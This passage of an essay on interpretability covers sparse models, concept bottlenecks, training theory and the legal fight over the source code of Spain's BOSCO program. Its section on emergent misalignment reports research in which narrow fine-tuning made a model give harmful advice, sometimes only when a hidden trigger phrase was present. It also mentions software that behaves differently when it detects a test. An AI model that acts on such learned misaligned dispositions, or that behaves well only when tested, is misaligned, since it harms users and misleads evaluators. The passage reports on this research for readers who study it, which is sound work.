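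Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that weights of zero need no explanation, so most parameters of a sparse model are interpretable. This is true but matters little, because if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% of a network's parameters would count as interpretable even if no one understood any of its calculations.

More importantly, the test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its input weights matter on those verbs and raise its activation. Others matter on "thought" and "believed" and lower it, which keeps the neuron from responding to verbs of thinking. The rule for a weight identifies the words on which it matters, but a reader also needs its sign, its size and the rest of the neuron to know its effect on them. Compared with such a rule, a coefficient in a linear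 model gives more information about what it does and less about when it matters.

### Layers of named concepts

Sparse training leaves it to researchers to name the parts afterwards. Designers can instead choose the names first and train a network to use them. They list some concepts, label training texts with them, and build a layer that has one entry for each. The loss then has a second term:

```
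loss = loss on the answer + λ·(loss on the concept labels)
```

In the strict form, called a concept bottleneck, everything after this layer receives only the named entries. The expert users in the 2025 study of human-machine collaboration worked with this type of network.

A strict bottleneck makes a language model's predictions worse, because the model loses whatever the list of concepts leaves out. If the list has "geography" and "capital city" but no entry for the country, the texts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" have the same concept values, so the model has to make the same prediction for both. If the two texts are equally common, the best it can do is give Paris and Rome a probability of one half each. Its loss on this question is then ln 2, or about 0.69, while an ordinary model answers almost perfectly. A longer list reduces the problem, but people have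 to label more concepts and read more entries.

A designer can recover the lost performance by also passing some unnamed entries to the later layers. These entries can then carry the country, but they can also carry anything else, including the information that the named entries should carry. An inspector might see the entry for "French" switched on and conclude that the model relies on it, although the later layers take the language from the unnamed entries.

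An entry can also carry information that its name does not describe, even without an extra channel. Suppose an entry for "complains about the service" is 0.9 for complaints in English and 0.8 for complaints in French. A reader who treats anything above 0.5 as a yes reads both as yes. But a later neuron that computes 10·(entry − 0.8) gets 1 for English and 0 for French, so its output distinguishes the two languages. Rounding every entry to 0 or 1 prevents this but loses some accuracy.

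Sixteen concepts rounded to yes or no still have 65,536 possible combinations, more than the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. In principle, a network could use the sixteen entries to encode the next token, regardless of the concepts they are named after. The penalty for wrong labels discourages this on labelled text but does not apply to unlabelled text.

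Measuring accuracy on the concept labels can't reveal such a bypass, since 0.9 and 0.8 both count as correct. Ablation is a better check. If the model predicts almost as well when an inspector fixes each named entry at its average, the information is reaching the output by another route.

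## What is known about training algorithms

Sparse training and concept layers change the training procedure to make the network more readable, but people can use them without understanding why the procedure works. Algorithmic transparency requires that understanding. Lipton asked whether training converges, whether it reaches a unique solution, and whether anyone can guarantee in advance that it will work on a new problem. His example of a transparent algorithm was the training of linear models.

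### Why least squares has one answer

Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors. Suppose a model has one coefficient b and no intercept, and the data are three cases with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes 3, 2 and 7:

```
loss = (3 − b)² + (2 − 2b)² + (7 − 3b)²
     = 14b² − 56b + 62
     = 14(b − 2)² + 6
```

The graph of this loss against b is a bowl-shaped curve with its lowest point at b = 2. It can't have a second minimum, because the coefficient of b² is the sum of the squared inputs, which is never negative.

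The same argument works for many coefficients. Let X be the table of inputs and v any direction in which the coefficients could move. The curvature of the loss along v is 2·|Xv|², where Xv lists how much each prediction changes. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the surface curves upward or stays flat in every direction. It is flat only if some change in the coefficients leaves every prediction unchanged, which happens when one input is an exact linear combination of the others. With two identical thermometers, for example, the bowl becomes a trough, and every pair of coefficients with the right sum minimizes the loss. If no input is a linear combination of the others, the solution is unique.

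Gradient descent finds the bottom of the bowl only if its steps are small enough. In a one-dimensional bowl with curvature λ, the loss is ½λx² and its slope is λx, so a step of size η gives

```
new x = x − η·λ·x = (1 − ηλ)·x
```

Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be above 0 and below 2/λ. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of λ = 20, where the upper limit on η is 0.1. The table starts at a distance of 1.

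| Step size | Factor | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.44 | 38.3 |

With a step size of 0.11, x jumps from one side of the bowl to the other and lands higher each time. In a bowl with several dimensions, the most curved direction limits the step size. If a second direction had a curvature of 1, a step size of 0.11 would steadily reduce the error in that direction while the first diverged. For a linear model, an analyst can calculate the curvature from the inputs before training. In the three-case example it is 28, so any step size below 1/14 works.

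### An algorithm that is easy to state but promises less

The usual method for training a decision tree takes only a few sentences to describe. It tries every possible split at the first node, keeps the one that reduces the error most, and repeats this in each branch without revisiting earlier choices. The procedure always stops but may not find the best tree.

Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of A and B is true, and all four combinations of A and B are equally common. A third variable, C, agrees with the outcome 60% of the time, whatever A and B are. The tree can test at most two variables per case. Neither A nor B alone helps predict the outcome, so the method tests C first. Adding A or B alone still doesn't help, so the tree is wrong in 40% of cases. A tree that tested A and then B would never be wrong, and a program that searches for a provably optimal small tree would find it.

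### A guarantee about the trainer is not a description of the model

Even the strongest guarantee about training does not establish what the model has learned. The three flu models in the discussion of coefficients were all unique least-squares solutions, yet the coefficient for vaccination was different in each. The logistic regression in the pneumonia project also had a bowl-shaped loss, and it still learned the misleading asthma pattern. A proof of convergence would have confirmed only that the model was the best fit to the hospital's records.

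People can understand what kinds of features a training algorithm learns without knowing anything about a particular trained network. In *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar gives the example that the algorithm learns edge detectors in the lowest layers of image networks.

A guarantee that training will reach the same solution each time narrows the possible causes when something looks wrong. If a linear model has a strange coefficient, an inspector can look for the cause in the data and the choice of inputs, because a different random seed or a longer run would have produced the same coefficient. With a neural network, the seed or the length of the run could also be the cause.

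### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

Fan and colleagues say that algorithmic transparency is hard to achieve in deep networks because the loss function is far from convex and there is no unique solution. They find it intriguing that training works well anyway.

Part of the explanation comes from networks with an enormous number of neurons per layer. If the weights move only slightly during training, the network's output is almost a linear function of those movements:

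```
output(x, w) ≈ output(x, w0) + slopes(x)·(w − w0)
```

Here w0 is the set of starting weights, and slopes(x) is how steeply the output for input x depends on each weight. The output can still be a complicated function of x, but training becomes a form of linear regression with the slopes as inputs. Multiplying the slopes of two examples weight by weight and adding the products gives a number K, the neural tangent kernel. K measures how far a training step on one example moves the prediction for the other.

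Suppose there are two training examples, and K is 2 between each example and itself and 1 between the two. The first prediction is too high by 1 and the second is correct. With a step size of 0.5, one step lowers the first prediction by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, which corrects it, and lowers the second by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, so it is now too low by 0.5. Later steps reduce the remaining error. In general, the errors shrink as they do in a bowl whose curvatures are the eigenvalues of the table of K values (here 3 and 1). If all the eigenvalues are positive and the step size is below the limit, every training error goes to zero.

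The weights of a wide network stay close to their starting values during training. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and each weight affects the output with a slope of about 0.01, each weight only has to move by 0.01 to change the output by 1. Weights move less in wider layers, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient descent from a random start very probably reaches zero training error for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a squared-error loss. The proof requires that no two inputs are multiples of each other and that the layer is wide enough. The required width grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples, which is a factor of 10^18 for 1,000 examples. Later proofs need fewer neurons, but the more serious problem is what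 such a network can learn.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out that the activations inside very wide networks hardly change during training when the last layer's output is divided by the square root of the width. These networks therefore don't learn features, and theory based on this infinite-width limit often overestimates how much data real networks need. They conclude that this is probably the wrong limit to study. Dividing by the width instead gives another limit, in which the weights have to move further and the networks do learn features.

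The scale of the output has the same effect in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the three-neuron network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. Inspecting the neurons would show what the first network had learned, but those of the second would still look random. The proofs are therefore strongest for networks where inspecting the parts is least useful.

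### Training at the edge of stability

Ordinary networks also violate a condition that most convergence proofs rely on, which is that the step size stays below 2/λ. Here λ is the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). As long as the condition holds, each step lowers the loss. But sharpness changes as the weights move, so the limit can't be calculated just once.

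Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness in networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. Sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered at or slightly above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They found this pattern, which they named the edge of stability, in image networks of many designs and in a transformer trained on text.

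The limit itself seems to keep the sharpness from rising further. In one run, the researchers reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again, stopping once training was back at the edge of stability.

Keeping the sharpness below the limit is possible but makes training very slow. In one standard image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, the step size would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. The same network finished training in 329 steps with a step size of 0.16, for which the limit on sharpness is only 12.5.

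By the arithmetic of the bowl, training beyond the limit should diverge. It doesn't, because large swings push the weights towards flatter regions. An invented loss with two parameters, x and s, shows how:

```
loss    = ½·s·x²
new x   = x − η·s·x
new s   = s − η·½·x²
```

The parameter s is the curvature in the x direction. The change in x switches sign when x does, but the change in s depends on x², so it lowers the curvature whichever side of the valley x is on. The table uses a step size of 0.1, which gives a limit of 20.

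| Step | x | Curvature s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| 5 | −1.52 | 20.6 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 19.9 | 33.1 |
| 15 | −1.48 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 18.8 | 7.0 |

The swings grow until they push the curvature below 20, then die down. In a real network, the sharpness would rise again and the cycle would repeat. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously analysed a simple function of this sort in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* and explained why its sharpness ends up close to the limit.

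### Predicting the average path

Following every swing is hard, especially when several directions reach the limit at once. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues follow the average path instead. Over many steps, the swings to either side cancel, but their push towards lower sharpness doesn't. When only one direction is at the limit, the average path is

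```
change in w = −η·(slope of loss + ½·σ²·slope of sharpness)
```

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. It has to be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising, which determines its value without any measurement of the swings themselves.

Cohen and colleagues compared this path, which they call a central flow, with training runs of six types of network. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights, while a path calculated without the sharpness term drifted away. It also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings. Cohen and colleagues derived a similar flow for RMSProp, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

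This is an impressive result for a theory of deep learning, but its scope is narrow. The derivation is informal, and the test networks were small because calculating a central flow takes much more computation than training. The predictions were less accurate with large step sizes, ReLU neurons, and cross-entropy loss. The theory also requires evaluating the network's loss at every point along the path, so it can't predict where training will end without following the path there. And because it treats the loss as a black box, it doesn't explain how lower sharpness affects what the network learns.

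Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, or Adam, a relative of RMSProp. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness under SGD didn't settle at a value the researchers could predict from the step size. The titles of recent papers show that theorists are still working on all of these cases. *Product-Stability* (2026) announces a convergence proof at the edge of stability, while *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) and *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) address the two practical methods. According to Simon and colleagues, no one has yet explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

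### Equivalent solutions and different ones

Lipton's second question is whether the solution is unique. The weights are not, because different sets of weights can produce the same function. In a hidden layer of ten tanh neurons, reordering the neurons along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Since tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. This can be done independently for each neuron, so there are 10! × 2^10 = 3,715,891,200 sets of weights for the same function. With relu neurons there are infinitely many, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

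These copies are harmless because they agree on every possible input. But training can also end at solutions that no such change can turn into each other, as with Poole and Mackworth's two small networks. Reordering and rescaling relu neurons can't change the signs of their outgoing weights. Both outgoing weights are positive in the hand-written network, but one is negative in the trained network, so the two networks work differently.

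Networks that work differently may still give the same answers on the test data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained groups of models, including image classifiers and a system for detecting eye disease. The models in each group differed only in their random seed. They scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, such as photographs with altered contrast or retinal images from a type of camera not used in the training data. The ordinary test scores gave no reason to prefer one model to another, so the seed in effect determined how each model behaved on the stress tests.

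Language models look more stable in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Performance, learned representations and the stages of training were generally very consistent across seeds, though a few runs were outliers. The two studies are compatible because *PolyPythias* mostly looked at typical behaviour, which the training data constrain well, while D'Amour and colleagues chose inputs on which the data allow models to differ.

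Simon and colleagues cite further evidence of similarity. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also warn that the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it, and they list the question as an open problem. Autoencoders are less reassuring because their features vary with the autoencoder's own random seed. Someone who inspects a network and then retrains it should therefore repeat the important tests, especially those for rare or unusual inputs.

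### Forecasting the loss

Developers can now predict some results before training a large model. Within one family of models, the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data or the computing power grows. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss is roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, as long as data and computing power are not limiting factors. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.84. If a small model has a loss of 4.00, the forecast is 3.36 for a model ten times larger and 2.82 for one a hundred times larger.

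OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Theory also helps developers choose settings such as the learning rate. Simon and colleagues explain that if developers scale a network's starting weights and step sizes with its width in a particular way, the best learning rate for a narrow model is close to the best one for a wide model. Developers can then tune the learning rate on the narrow model, with less computation.

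Scaling laws summarize experimental results. Simon and colleagues say that nobody can reliably derive the exponents from the data and the architecture in realistic settings. Developers first have to fit the curve to smaller models of the same kind, so the fitted curve may not hold for a new kind of problem.

The loss is also a poor measure of particular abilities, because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a larger model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by (4.605 − 0.010)/10,000, or about 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve. However, OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, so some abilities are predictable if developers measure them separately in smaller models. OpenAI also reported a task on which earlier models had got worse with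 size, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Emergent misalignment

Developers also want to know how a model will behave with users, and a 2025 result surprised researchers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (continued its training on a small set of new examples). The 6,000 examples were requests for code, answered with code that had security flaws the answer didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

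Insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the requests in the training examples explained that it was for a security class. In another version, the flawed code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model was then misaligned mainly when the trigger was present, so an ordinary test without it would have missed the problem.

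Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publication, they asked other researchers to judge how surprising various possible results would be, and the actual results were rated highly unexpected. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) then produced the effect with other narrow training data, such as bad medical advice, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It also showed that a single rank-one change to the weights was enough to produce the effect.

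*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, later gave a partial explanation by comparing autoencoder latents before and after fine-tuning. One latent, which they associated with a toxic persona, strongly influenced the misaligned answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. This suggests that the original fine-tuning strengthened a general pattern the model already contained.

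The training algorithm worked as intended and lowered the loss on the examples. A proof of convergence would not have predicted the model's answers to unrelated questions. Wide-network theory might one day help predict them. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model changes it in a nearly linear way. If so, researchers could use the tangent kernel between the insecure code and an unrelated question to predict how training on the code would shift the model's answer, but they would still have to think of the question first.

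### Reading structure from the course of training

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, tries to connect the shape of the loss with the structure of what a model has learned. It starts from the fact that equally good solutions can take up very different amounts of room. Compare two losses, each with two weights between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Share of weights with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 |
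|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| (w1·w2)² | 5.6% | 0.8% |

The first loss is zero at a single point, while the second is zero whenever either weight is zero. Far more combinations of weights therefore bring the second loss close to its minimum, and their share shrinks more slowly as the cutoff for "close" is lowered. The learning coefficient, c, measures this rate of shrinkage and is 1 for the first loss and ½ for the second. A lower value means a simpler solution, in the sense that the weights can be set less precisely.

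The theory assumes that learning weighs all possible weights by how well they explain the data, as Bayesian statistics does. For n training examples, it then favours the solution with the lowest value of

```
n·loss + c·ln n
```

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.101 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.100 and a coefficient of 30. With 100,000 examples, their totals are about 10,215 and 10,345, so the simple solution is preferred because its total is lower. With a million examples, the totals are about 101,138 and 100,414, so the complex solution is preferred. The switch happens at around 250,000 examples. The theory therefore predicts that learning moves through distinct stages, from simpler to more complex solutions.

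In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for such stages by estimating the learning coefficient of a small transformer throughout its training. They used changes in the coefficient to divide the training into stages, several of which matched the appearance of known mechanisms. One of these mechanisms was the two-step search for an earlier token and its successor, which Christensen and Smith later recovered from a network's weights.

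Researchers could use this to decide when to look inside a network, instead of examining every stage of training. But a change in the coefficient doesn't show what changed in the network, so they still have to find the mechanism by other means. The theory also describes Bayesian learning, and its results may not apply to gradient descent, which follows a single path. Simon and colleagues see this research as having the same goal as theirs but using different tools.

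### Lipton's claims in 2026

Lipton's claim that training a linear model converges to a unique solution still holds, given the condition on its inputs. His claim that nobody understands how deep learning's training procedures work is now too sweeping. For full-batch gradient descent on small, smooth networks, researchers can explain why training doesn't diverge and predict the path it takes. Simon and colleagues argue that these results begin a "learning mechanics" comparable to branches of physics. They also call the current understanding primitive and say that practitioners still find most of their methods by trial and error. One of their open questions is why Adam trains large language models better than SGD.

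Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding training to its complexity rather than to secrecy, since whoever runs the training can record every weight, gradient and loss. That may be too optimistic about dispositions like those Betley and colleagues found, because a theory of loss and sharpness can be accurate without containing any quantity that corresponds to harmful advice. Simon and colleagues accept that questions of meaning will need other methods.

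Lipton's remaining claim, that nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning will work on a new problem, still holds. But he was comparing this with a different guarantee for linear models. Least squares is certain to find the linear model that best fits the data, but that model may still predict badly, and nobody can rule that out before seeing the data. Simon and colleagues cite a theorem that no learning method can generalise on arbitrary data, so no algorithm could be guaranteed to work on every new problem. When a linear model fails, however, its user knows that the training was not at fault, because no other coefficients would have fitted the data better.

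## What source code reveals and what it leaves out

Theories of training mainly help people who already have access to a system. Outsiders first need someone to give them the code, and what they can learn from it depends on whether it contains the rule for making decisions. In an ordinary program, programmers write that rule into the code. One example is BOSCO, which the Spanish government uses to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills.

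### How Civio found errors in BOSCO

The discount goes to households that the law counts as vulnerable, including people on low incomes, some pensioners and some large families. Since late 2017, electricity companies have entered applicants' details into BOSCO, which checks them against official records and displays a positive or negative result. The company must follow the result, and rejected applicants get no explanation. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports that about 1.5 million households had been approved by the end of 2018 and over half a million rejected, though BOSCO was at fault in only some of the rejections.

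Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public bodies, had built an online guide to the application process. Dozens of people called to say that BOSCO had wrongly rejected them. In September 2018, Civio asked the responsible ministry for the program's specification, test results and source code. Civio eventually received two documents, one describing what the program does and the other listing types of applicant with the expected result for each. In *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), Civio says it discovered from these documents that the software was rejecting eligible people.

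AlgorithmWatch gives the example of a retired widow who applied on the basis of her income. BOSCO rejected her automatically, though her status might have qualified her even with an income above the limit. Civio also claimed that the program asked large families for a form of consent that the regulations didn't require. The first court to hear the case considered these claims unfounded. It said that when BOSCO lacks the information for a check, it reports this, and the applicant can then submit documents.

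Civio found the alleged errors without seeing any code. Comparing a specification with the law can show that officials misunderstood a rule, but not that a programmer departed from the specification. Suppose the specification grants the discount for incomes up to and including a limit, and the programmer writes `income < limit` instead of `income <= limit`. Applicants with incomes exactly at the limit are then denied the discount. The specification looks correct, and test cases reveal the mistake only if one of them has exactly that income.

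### The refusals and the judgment

Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the documents in February 2019 but held that intellectual property rights protected the code. Two courts agreed, in 2021 and 2024, and added security as a reason. They relied on a report by a government official who warned that attackers could study the code for flaws that nobody else knew about. They might then read records of applicants' disabilities or of gender violence against them, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A second report, from the National Cryptologic Centre, said that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe. The courts also reasoned that the regulations, not the software, determine whether a rejection is lawful, and that applicants could appeal.

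Spain's Supreme Court overturned these decisions on 11 September 2025 (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright and that disclosure carried some risk. But Spanish law requires courts to weigh such interests against the public interest in access, and the lower courts hadn't done so. Copyright mainly exists to reward investment and protect sales, which matters less for a program that the state wrote to carry out its own duties. The Cryptologic Centre's security warning applied to all software, so if it were enough to refuse access, nobody could obtain the source code of any public program.

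The judges also doubted that appeals were an adequate safeguard, because rejected applicants don't know what to dispute and an automated error affects everyone in the same situation. They added that outside scrutiny might make the program safer by exposing flaws early, but acknowledged that this benefit was as hypothetical as the risk.

The Tribunal Supremo concluded that Civio needed BOSCO's code, not just a description of how it works, to check exactly whether the program follows the law. The income limit example supports this. Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the judgment a goal for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes Civio's plans to challenge other public bodies that resist the precedent, but does not mention Civio receiving BOSCO's code. It is unclear whether the code has arrived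 since, and no analysis of it seems to be public.

Source code can reveal steps that a program's published description leaves out. New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to estimate whether a suspect's DNA was part of a mixed sample. In 2016, a federal judge let a defence expert examine the code. ProPublica reported the following year that he had found the program discarding some of the DNA data, a step that its developers had not disclosed. The medical examiner's office defended the program.

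### Why reading a program may not settle what it does

Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold the people who run a system accountable. Most of their reasons apply even to programs written entirely by hand.

Perfectly readable code can behave in ways that nobody can predict. This program starts with a positive whole number n:

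```
while n > 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    otherwise:    n = 3·n + 1
```

Starting from 6, a program that computes the Collatz sequence goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1, and stops. Mathematicians have never proved that it stops for every starting number.

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, sets a general limit on what an algorithm can determine from a program's source code. It applies to properties of a program's behavior, such as never rejecting a widow, rather than properties of its text, such as having 200 lines. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

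To see why, take any program Q that needs no input, and add a line:

```
run Q
reject every widow
```

The combined program rejects widows if Q stops. If Q runs forever, the program never reaches the second line, so it never rejects anyone. A procedure that could determine whether any given program ever rejects a widow could therefore also determine whether any given Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every Q.

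The theorem rules out a universal checker that a regulator could run on any code a company hands over, but it can still be possible to prove that one particular program treats widows correctly. If a program makes a fixed number of comparisons and then stops, as an eligibility check easily can, a careful reader may be able to cover every case. Kroll and colleagues recommend writing important programs so that such proofs are feasible.

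Testing doesn't require understanding the code, but it covers only a small share of possible inputs. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions and an income in whole euros from 1 to 50,000 allows about 54 trillion combinations of answers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take 1.7 years. If a fault affects one combination in a million, a million random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. Someone reading the code might notice the faulty line in minutes.

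A program can also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. Testers had followed the official procedure without discovering this.

A program's behaviour also depends on data outside it. BOSCO consults records from the tax agency and the social security system, so an outdated record can lead to a wrong rejection even if the code is correct. Civio could read all of the code without learning how often this happens.

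If a program makes random choices, its code can't show whether a past result was honest. Suppose a housing office draws a winner from ten applicants with the instruction `winner = random(0, 9)`, and applicant 3 wins. The instruction is fair, but the office could have run it once or kept running it until a friend won. Running it again won't reveal which happened, because it will probably pick someone else either way. Recording the random seed lets others repeat the draw, but the office could have tried seeds until one picked applicant 3, which would take ten tries on average.

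Reading source code cannot prove that it belongs to the program in use. An organisation could disclose one version and run another, or update the program the next day. Even honest disclosure may not be enough, because a computer normally runs a translation of the source code into machine instructions. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to alter the translating program so that it secretly added a back door to other programs, without leaving any sign of it in their source code.

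### Committing to a program in advance

Kroll and colleagues' main remedy is to make people commit to their choices before they can benefit from changing them. A cryptographic commitment does this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can recover a sufficiently unpredictable text from its hash or find another text with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits its owner to the text without revealing it.

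A housing office could use one to run its lottery. The ten applicants have the numbers 0 to 9.

1. The office publishes the final list of applicants. It chooses a secret number, say 7, and publishes the hash of that number together with a long random string.
2. Someone rolls a ten-sided die in public and gets 6.
3. The office reveals the 7 and the random string. Anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches the published one.
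4. The winner is the remainder when 7 + 6 is divided by 10, which is applicant 3.

The office had to choose the 7 before it knew about the 6, and the person who rolled the die didn't know about the 7. If either number is random and the two sides don't collude, every applicant has the same chance. Without the random string, anyone could compute the hashes of all ten numbers and see which one the office had chosen. The office can still refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result, but everyone will notice.

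This version requires a public list of applicants. If the office needs to keep information private, it can add a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Suppose the office has put all ten applicants on a waiting list in random order and wants to prove that nobody is missing, without revealing anyone's place. It publishes a separate commitment to each entry, like ten numbered envelopes. It then makes a second set of commitments to the same names in a newly shuffled order, and a coin toss determines what it has to do next:

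- On heads, it opens the second set, and everyone can see that each applicant appears exactly once.
- On tails, it shows which entry of the second set matches which entry of the first. Some types of commitment allow the office to prove that two entries contain the same name without opening either.

Neither answer reveals the order of the original list. But if that list omits someone, the office can't prepare a second set that passes both checks, so it has at least a 50% chance of failing. After twenty rounds, each with a new shuffle, the chance that the omission goes undetected is less than one in a million.

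More general methods can prove that a whole computation was correct. An agency could commit to its program in advance and attach a proof to each later decision. Applicants could then check that the committed program had produced the decision from their data, without seeing the program or anyone else's data. This would help answer the objection that disclosed code may not be the code in use. Such proofs take far more computation than the original decision, and the agency has to design the system for them from the start, so they could not verify decisions that BOSCO has already made.

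These proofs also establish only that an agency followed its rule. An agency could commit to a rule that unlawfully excludes widows and then prove that it applied the rule flawlessly. Someone still has to examine the rule, or the agency has to prove something more about it, such as that it never uses an applicant's race. Kroll and colleagues therefore want designers to decide which properties a system must have before they build it. That is hard to do because designers may not notice that they have handled a situation wrongly, which is what happened with BOSCO if Civio is right.

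### When the rule is in the weights

A program with a learned model has all these problems, and its code doesn't even contain the rule. Here is a tiny example in which both inputs are 0 or 1:

```
function approve(low_income, large_family):
    w = load("weights")
    score = w[1]·low_income + w[2]·large_family
    return score > w[3]
```

The code multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Three different files of weights give three different rules:

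| Weights | Who gets the discount |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1.5 | Large families with a low income |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Large families and anyone with a low income |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | Large families, whatever their income |

Someone with only the code couldn't tell which of these rules the program applies. In a larger network, the same few lines of code compute many layers, so adding millions of weights hardly lengthens the program. Changing one or two settings in Karpathy's 200-line language model, for example, would give it many more parameters.

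The code around a model can still show which input variables the model receives, how the program prepares them, and whether any hand-written rules change the result afterwards. If programmers had added a line that rejected every applicant from a certain postcode, disclosing the code would expose it. X has published code for the system that ranks posts in its feed, and readers can check it for similar rules. But finding no discriminatory line in the code doesn't rule out discrimination, because the model's weights may have the same effect.

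### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell explained in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) that people call algorithms opaque for three reasons. Companies and governments may keep them secret. Most people can't read code, even when they have it. And machine-learning systems can be hard to understand even for specialists who have the code and know how the training works, because the systems combine many inputs in ways that don't correspond to human reasoning.

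Disclosing source code directly addresses only secrecy. It doesn't teach people to read code, but those who can are then able to examine it for others. Most applicants for the electricity discount couldn't check BOSCO themselves, and Civio wanted the code so it could check the program for them. Such work takes time and money, and a large system may have many parts that no single programmer fully understands.

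Disclosing source code is at most a first step towards addressing the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. Burrell's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain an 8 as two loops, one above the other, but the network doesn't divide the task into such recognisable shapes. Anyone who examines its hidden neurons will see numbers with no clear meaning. Researchers have since had partial success using sparse autoencoders to find readable features in language models. This doesn't change Burrell's main point, because the method requires the model's weights and activations, which source code alone doesn't provide.

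Someone who demands "transparency" should therefore say what prevents them from understanding the system. For BOSCO, the main obstacle was secrecy, which a court could remove. Had the government used a large neural network instead, the same judgment would have given Civio a much less useful file.

### Arguments for and against opening the code

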